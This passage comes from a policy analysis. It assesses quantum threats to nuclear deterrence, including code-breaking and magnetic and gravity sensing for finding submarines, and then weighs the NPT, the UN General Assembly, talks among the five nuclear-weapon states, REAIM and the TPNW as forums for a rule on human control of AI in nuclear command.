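Quantum computers also get only the square-root speedup of Grover's algorithm on many optimisation problems, and slow hardware can cancel it out. Suppose a supercomputer tests a trillion possible plans at a billion a second, which takes about 17 minutes. A quantum computer would need only a million steps, but if each step took 10,000 logical operations of 15 microseconds, the job would take almost two days. The quantum computer would be faster on a large enough problem, but a military planner's problems may not be that large.

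Experiments are still tiny. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase had tested a well-known optimisation algorithm. Their largest run used 12 logical qubits.

### Finding submarines

Quantum sensing, which does not involve a quantum computer, could matter more for nuclear weapons than simulation or optimisation because it might make submarines easier to find. The European Leadership Network's *Quantum Technology and Submarine Near-Invulnerability* (2020) explains that hidden submarines discourage a first strike because they can retaliate. A government that lost confidence that its submarines could stay hidden would have more reason to launch on warning. Britain and France would have the most to fear because each normally keeps only one missile submarine on patrol.

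A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Navies already search for this distortion with magnetic detectors on aircraft. One quantum version uses a laser to measure how atoms in a small cell of gas respond to the field, and another uses a superconducting loop.

The main limit is that a submarine's magnetic distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. At five kilometres, the signal is a thousandth as strong as at 500 metres. A sensor also has to separate it from the magnetic effects of waves, rocks on the seabed, solar activity and the aircraft carrying the sensor. A more sensitive instrument picks up more of this background too.

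Warrior Maven's *Could this technology make stealth submarines obsolete* cites an estimated range of 6 kilometres for a superconducting sensor, compared with a few hundred metres for an ordinary detector. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour would need about 2,500 hours to search a patrol area of a million square kilometres with a range of 500 metres on either side, but about 208 hours with a range of 6 kilometres. The submarine could still travel a long way in that time. Twenty such aircraft could finish in about ten hours, so navies would have reason to worry if the sensor performed that well at sea. But the aircraft would also need to know roughly where to look and be able to fly there safely.

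In April 2025 a team from China's main state space company described one such sensor, an atomic magnetometer that hangs from a drone, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Tests Drone-Mounted Quantum Sensor That Could Reshape Submarine Detection* (2025). The team designed it to remove the blind spots that ordinary detectors have at low latitudes, including in the South China Sea, but said it still needed tests in harsher conditions. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to choose at least three quantum sensor projects for use by 30 September 2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Uncertain quantum future presents 'existential threat' to US military missions, DOD warns*. The order does not require any of them to detect submarines.

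Gravity sensors, which can measure tiny differences in gravity by timing the fall of atoms, are a less promising way to find submarines. A submerged submarine weighs about as much as the water it pushes aside, so it barely changes the total mass in that part of the sea. The sensor would have to detect the uneven arrangement of heavy and light parts inside the hull, and that signal fades even faster with distance than the submarine's magnetic signal.

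Experts disagree about how much easier submarines will be to find. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator for New START, wrote about "the advent of second-strike vulnerability" in a 2021 article cited in CISSM's *Sensibility about Sensing* (2024), though her concern covers more than quantum sensors. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises scepticism about claims that quantum radar will be a "submarine killer", because noise and lost signals will limit its range. Coy's *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2025) says that uncertainty about the technology contributes to confusion in policy debates.

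Quantum technology can also help submarines hide. Britain has tested quantum clocks on board for navigation without satellites, according to Forecast International's *The Future of Submarine Tracking Through Quantum Research and the AUKUS Partnership* (2025). Submarines are easier to find near the surface, and one that can navigate accurately for longer has less need to go there for a satellite signal.

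### Which danger comes first?

The table ranks the possibilities by plausibility. The dates are rough judgements based on the hardware in late 2026, and faster progress in AI-assisted research could bring them forward.

| Possible danger | Plausibility | Earliest realistic date | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decrypting old military messages | High for ordinary networks, lower for the main nuclear links | Early 2030s; recording can happen now | Building a large, reliable quantum computer |
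| Forging signatures to plant software | Moderate | Early 2030s | Reaching the equipment before its owner replaces the old signatures |
| Better detection of submarines at short range | Moderate | Late 2020s | Background noise |
| Tracking submarines across an ocean | Low | Unknown | Rapid loss of signal with distance |
| Better weapons design | Low | Mid-2030s or later | Lack of a proven advantage over ordinary computers |
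| Better target planning | Very low | Mid-2030s or later | Missing information about targets |
| Forging a launch order | Very low | Unknown | Shared secret codes and checks by crews |

Guterres's claim is therefore reasonable as a warning about the 2030s, but there is little evidence that quantum computing has already made nuclear war more likely. The risks would rank differently by severity, because tracking every missile submarine at once would upset nuclear deterrence far more than reading old messages. Governments have good reason to keep studying submarine tracking even though it is unlikely.

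A government can do much to protect itself from code-breaking without an agreement with its rivals. New encryption works whether or not other countries adopt it, and nobody has to inspect their computers. But it cannot protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, so each year of delay gives the enemy more to decrypt later.

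## Is the NPT the right place to make rules on AI?

Any government can replace its own weak encryption, but governments need a forum to agree on a shared rule about human control of nuclear weapons, and Guterres chose the NPT. The treaty is a poor place to write a rule about AI, because any party can block a text and the parties cannot adopt one before 2031. It is still a good place to make the nuclear-weapon states explain their promises.

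### The case for the NPT

The NPT includes the five nuclear-weapon states and almost every country that would suffer from their mistakes. It is also the only treaty that legally obliges all five to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. However, diplomats from only about 130 of the 191 parties took part in the 2026 Review Conference, according to Flatoff and Kimball.

A rule on AI could build on an existing commitment. In their 2010 final document, the parties called on the five nuclear-weapon states to reduce "the risk of accidental use of nuclear weapons" and to consider other countries' interest in lower alert levels. A launch caused by faulty warning software would be very close to such an accident. Kimball notes that even the modest draft of May 2026 would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010.

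Article VI is a weaker basis, because a rule about software does not remove any warheads. Supporters could argue that a race to automate is part of the arms race the article is meant to end, but the nuclear-weapon states would probably reject that reading.

The NPT has also prompted governments to write down policies that others can compare, though its Review Conference has never agreed on a text about human control. The United States, Britain and France prepared their 2022 pledge on human control for that year's conference, and Russia and the United States put their latest statements in their reports to the 2026 conference.

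NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, credits the NPT with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, and argues that the norms and institutions that grew out of it would be extremely hard to rebuild. This is a strong reason to preserve the treaty, but it does not show that the treaty should cover AI. The treaty is already struggling, and another dispute might weaken it further.

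### Could technology help the treaty?

Some analysts think AI could ease the old disputes. In January 2026 the European Leadership Network published *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, a commentary by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026). They complained that NPT debates concentrate on the dangers of AI in nuclear command. At the 2025 preparatory meeting, for example, Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation", and Brazil said that AI in command systems made nuclear use more likely. Few delegations discussed what the technology could do for inspections or nuclear energy.

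The IAEA already uses machine learning to analyse public information and large sets of safeguards data. American laboratories use machine learning to trace smuggled nuclear material by comparing samples with a database. Detectors for antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit, could reveal changes in the power or fuel of reactors that inspectors cannot enter.

Schiff and Ashtakala wanted the United States, Britain and France to form an informal coalition with the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly Western non-nuclear-weapon states. The coalition would:

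- draw attention to the benefits of new technology in speeches and working papers;
- call for a technical dialogue at the conference on AI, verification and non-proliferation;
- lead the creation of a centre to train reactor operators in developing countries, support their regulators and conduct joint research.

These proposals suit the NPT well. Articles III and IV already cover inspections and peaceful nuclear energy, the IAEA has the expertise, and countries without nuclear weapons would gain something. But none would restrict AI in command systems. A coalition led by three nuclear powers might also look like an attempt to change the subject.

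The conference did little to support the hope that technology would break the deadlock, since a technical dialogue on AI could hardly have settled the dispute over Iran.

### Why the NPT is a poor place to write the rule

The outcome document is a package, so a state that has no objection to the paragraph on AI can still block that paragraph by rejecting something else. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the last three conferences each deadlocked over one regional issue: a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East in 2015, the war in Ukraine in 2022, and Iran in 2026. He concludes that Review Conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. This is sensible advice but hard to enforce, because a state with a regional grievance can block the document just as any other state can.

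Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also describes the conferences as becoming a place to air regional and bilateral grievances, and reports that Iran joined Russia and China in blocking even the proposal to improve the review process. UNIDIR's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026), a November review by the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that divisions persist in all three of the treaty's main areas: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

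Amending the treaty would be harder still. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and then binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have never amended the NPT, so if it does "evolve", as Guterres asked, it will almost certainly be through political texts.

Such a text would also not cover India and Pakistan, whose leaders would have some of the shortest warning times. India told the First Committee in October 2026 that it wants a "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable" framework for nuclear disarmament, according to Times of Oman's *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN* (2026). India has long objected that the NPT discriminates by allowing only five countries to have nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to accept a rule written by the treaty's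 parties.

AI can change a great deal between Review Conferences. The 2022 conference ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one did not begin until April 2026. A rule about what people must do would last longer than one that named particular kinds of AI, which could be out of date before the parties met to revise it. The preparatory meetings from 2028 to 2030 could work on the wording, but they cannot adopt an outcome document for the conference.

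UN officials may not have expected much from the NPT on AI. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that talks on AI in nuclear command were under way in Geneva and elsewhere and that the NPT review might not deal with military AI directly, according to an apparently automated summary by Citizen Portal. In October the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) rightly concluded that the conference had "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons".

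### The alternatives

| Forum | Who takes part | Legal force | Result so far on human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPT Review Conference | 191 parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Political, if nobody objects | Language drafted and dropped |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Recommendation | Resolution in 2025, with no nuclear-armed state in favour |
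| Talks among the five | The nuclear-weapon states | Political so far | No joint statement by all five |
| US-China talks | Two states | Political | Joint affirmation in 2024 |
| REAIM summits | Governments that choose to attend | Voluntary | A sentence in the 2024 action plan |
| TPNW | 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed | Treaty binds members only | Appeal to the nuclear-armed states in December 2026 |

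**The General Assembly** has the widest membership, meets every year, and gives no state a veto over its resolutions. In 2025 more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. But its First Committee produces so many texts that one more has little effect. The United Nations counted 63 draft resolutions and decisions that year, of which only 14 passed without a vote. Reaching Critical Will calls the committee a "resolution-generating machine" that votes on repetitive texts year after year.

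The 2026 session showed again that resolutions can win large majorities. On 27 October, Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament passed by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, up from 145 votes in favour in each of the previous three years, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *日本の核廃絶決議案、国連第一委で150か国の賛成で採択 中ロなど7か国が反対* (2026). The seven opponents included China, Russia, North Korea, Israel and South Africa. South Africa would soon preside over the TPNW conference, so even a popular text can lose support among committed advocates of disarmament. A resolution on autonomous weapons won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. AI in nuclear command was also due on the agenda, but public reports do not make clear whether the committee voted on a new text.

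The Assembly can also arrange talks. In 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the more popular resolution on military AI in general. Their delegates told the United Nations that its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Three days is short, but participants could discuss what "human control" means without the outcome of an entire treaty review depending on it.

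**Talks among the five** nuclear-weapon states would involve the governments that can change most of the relevant systems. The five have met since 2009, and in 2015 they published a shared glossary of nuclear terms, so they have some practice at agreeing on definitions. In January 2022 they jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, but Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later.

Each of the five has separately said that people decide on nuclear use, so they should be able to say it jointly. A joint statement would probably cover little beyond that decision. Countries without nuclear weapons would have no part in drafting it, and many would see it as a substitute for disarmament.

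**The United States and China** have made faster progress together than any larger group, with the 2024 statement and the September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents. Two leaders can agree on wording in one meeting. But Russia, which has more usable warheads than any other country and objected to the NPT language, is not involved. Other countries also have no regular opportunity to ask Washington and Beijing what they meant.

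**The REAIM summits**, on responsible AI in the military domain, are informal meetings of governments, companies and researchers. They began in the Netherlands in 2023 and moved to South Korea in 2024 and Spain in February 2026. The 2024 plan repeated the Western pledge on human control, which is broader than the US-China statement. The sponsors could keep that pledge because they did not need Russia's consent. But the governments that matter most can decline to endorse what the summits produce. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in Spain endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

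The negotiations on autonomous weapons suggest that a group with a single subject can agree on a definition, though slowly. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the states committed to developing regulations by 2028, though Russian opposition weakened the agreement, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. Governments had been discussing the subject in expert meetings for more than a decade. Their agreement on a definition is relevant to nuclear weapons because Russia's main complaint about human control of those weapons is that the terms are undefined.

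Governments can also act alone. UNIDIR's *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026) examines how unilateral measures can reduce nuclear risks and revive arms control when cooperation is under strain. A country could publish a list of warning tasks that only people may perform and invite others to do the same. Bush and Gorbachev took a similar approach to tactical nuclear weapons in 1991.

The most promising route probably uses several forums. The five nuclear-weapon states, or the United States and China with Russia joining later, could agree on a short list of actions that only people may perform. The other NPT parties could then question them about the list at the preparatory meetings and try to get it into the 2031 document. The General Assembly would still be needed to reach the four nuclear-armed states that the NPT does not cover. Any plan that would bind Russia and the United States,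 including this one, depends on both wanting to talk.

### The appeal of 4 December 2026

The TPNW's members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It focused mainly on verifying disarmament and helping communities harmed by nuclear use and testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that speakers at a forum of campaigners and experts before the conference warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to defuse a crisis. The panel included Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat.

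On the last day, the parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. They warned that AI and other new technologies in command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". The mention of early warning is useful because it is unclear whether the Chinese and Russian pledges cover it.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Almost 150 countries attended: 75 parties to the treaty, 26 states that have signed but not ratified it, and 46 observers. The appeal came from the 75 parties, and attending did not commit the other states to it.

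According to Perera (2026), in a personal blog, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, the parties adopted the declaration by consensus and made their 15-member scientific advisory group permanent. Consensus was much easier than at the NPT because nobody present had a nuclear arsenal to defend. The TPNW already forbids its members to have nuclear weapons, so a rule on human control would not change what they do.

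Melissa Parke of ICAN argued that the conference affected the nuclear powers even though they were absent, noting that Britain had just opened an inquiry about the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had widened compensation for victims of its own tests. The timing gives her argument some support, but both countries have faced domestic pressure over their tests for decades. No comparable group of voters is demanding human control of warning software. The advisory group may be more useful, since it could publish technical definitions without the nuclear-armed states' permission.

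### Did the failure in May weaken the norm?

The best argument that the conference weakened the norm, or shared expectation, of human control is that governments considered a written commitment and then removed it. Since May, an official who wants to automate part of a command system can say that the NPT parties declined to require human control. Russia objected openly and suffered no visible consequences. Other delegations also saw how little influence they had over the final draft, which, according to Reaching Critical Will, quoted by InDepthNews, "conveys the sense that it was written by the nuclear-armed states".

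The best counterargument is that the parties adopted nothing, so the weaker sentence on "risks and benefits" did not replace a stronger one. Schiff and Ashtakala note that the 2022 draft, which also failed, called only for more regular dialogue on emerging technologies. Russia described the 2026 language as unnecessary but did not claim a right to let machines decide. Uppsala University (2026) describes interest in the risks of AI among a wide range of parties and expects the discussions to continue, including outside the NPT.

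For the launch decision, events since May favour the second argument. No government has withdrawn its pledge, and in November Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The TPNW appeal added the support of 75 governments, though most probably held that view already.

The first argument is stronger on accountability. Nakamitsu said after the conference that the parties "need to visibly make a commitment" through measurable steps to stop confidence in the treaty from falling further, according to Inter Press Service. The nuclear-weapon states avoided such a commitment on AI. The plan to have other parties question them about their national reports also failed, so each can keep saying that humans are in control without having to explain how.
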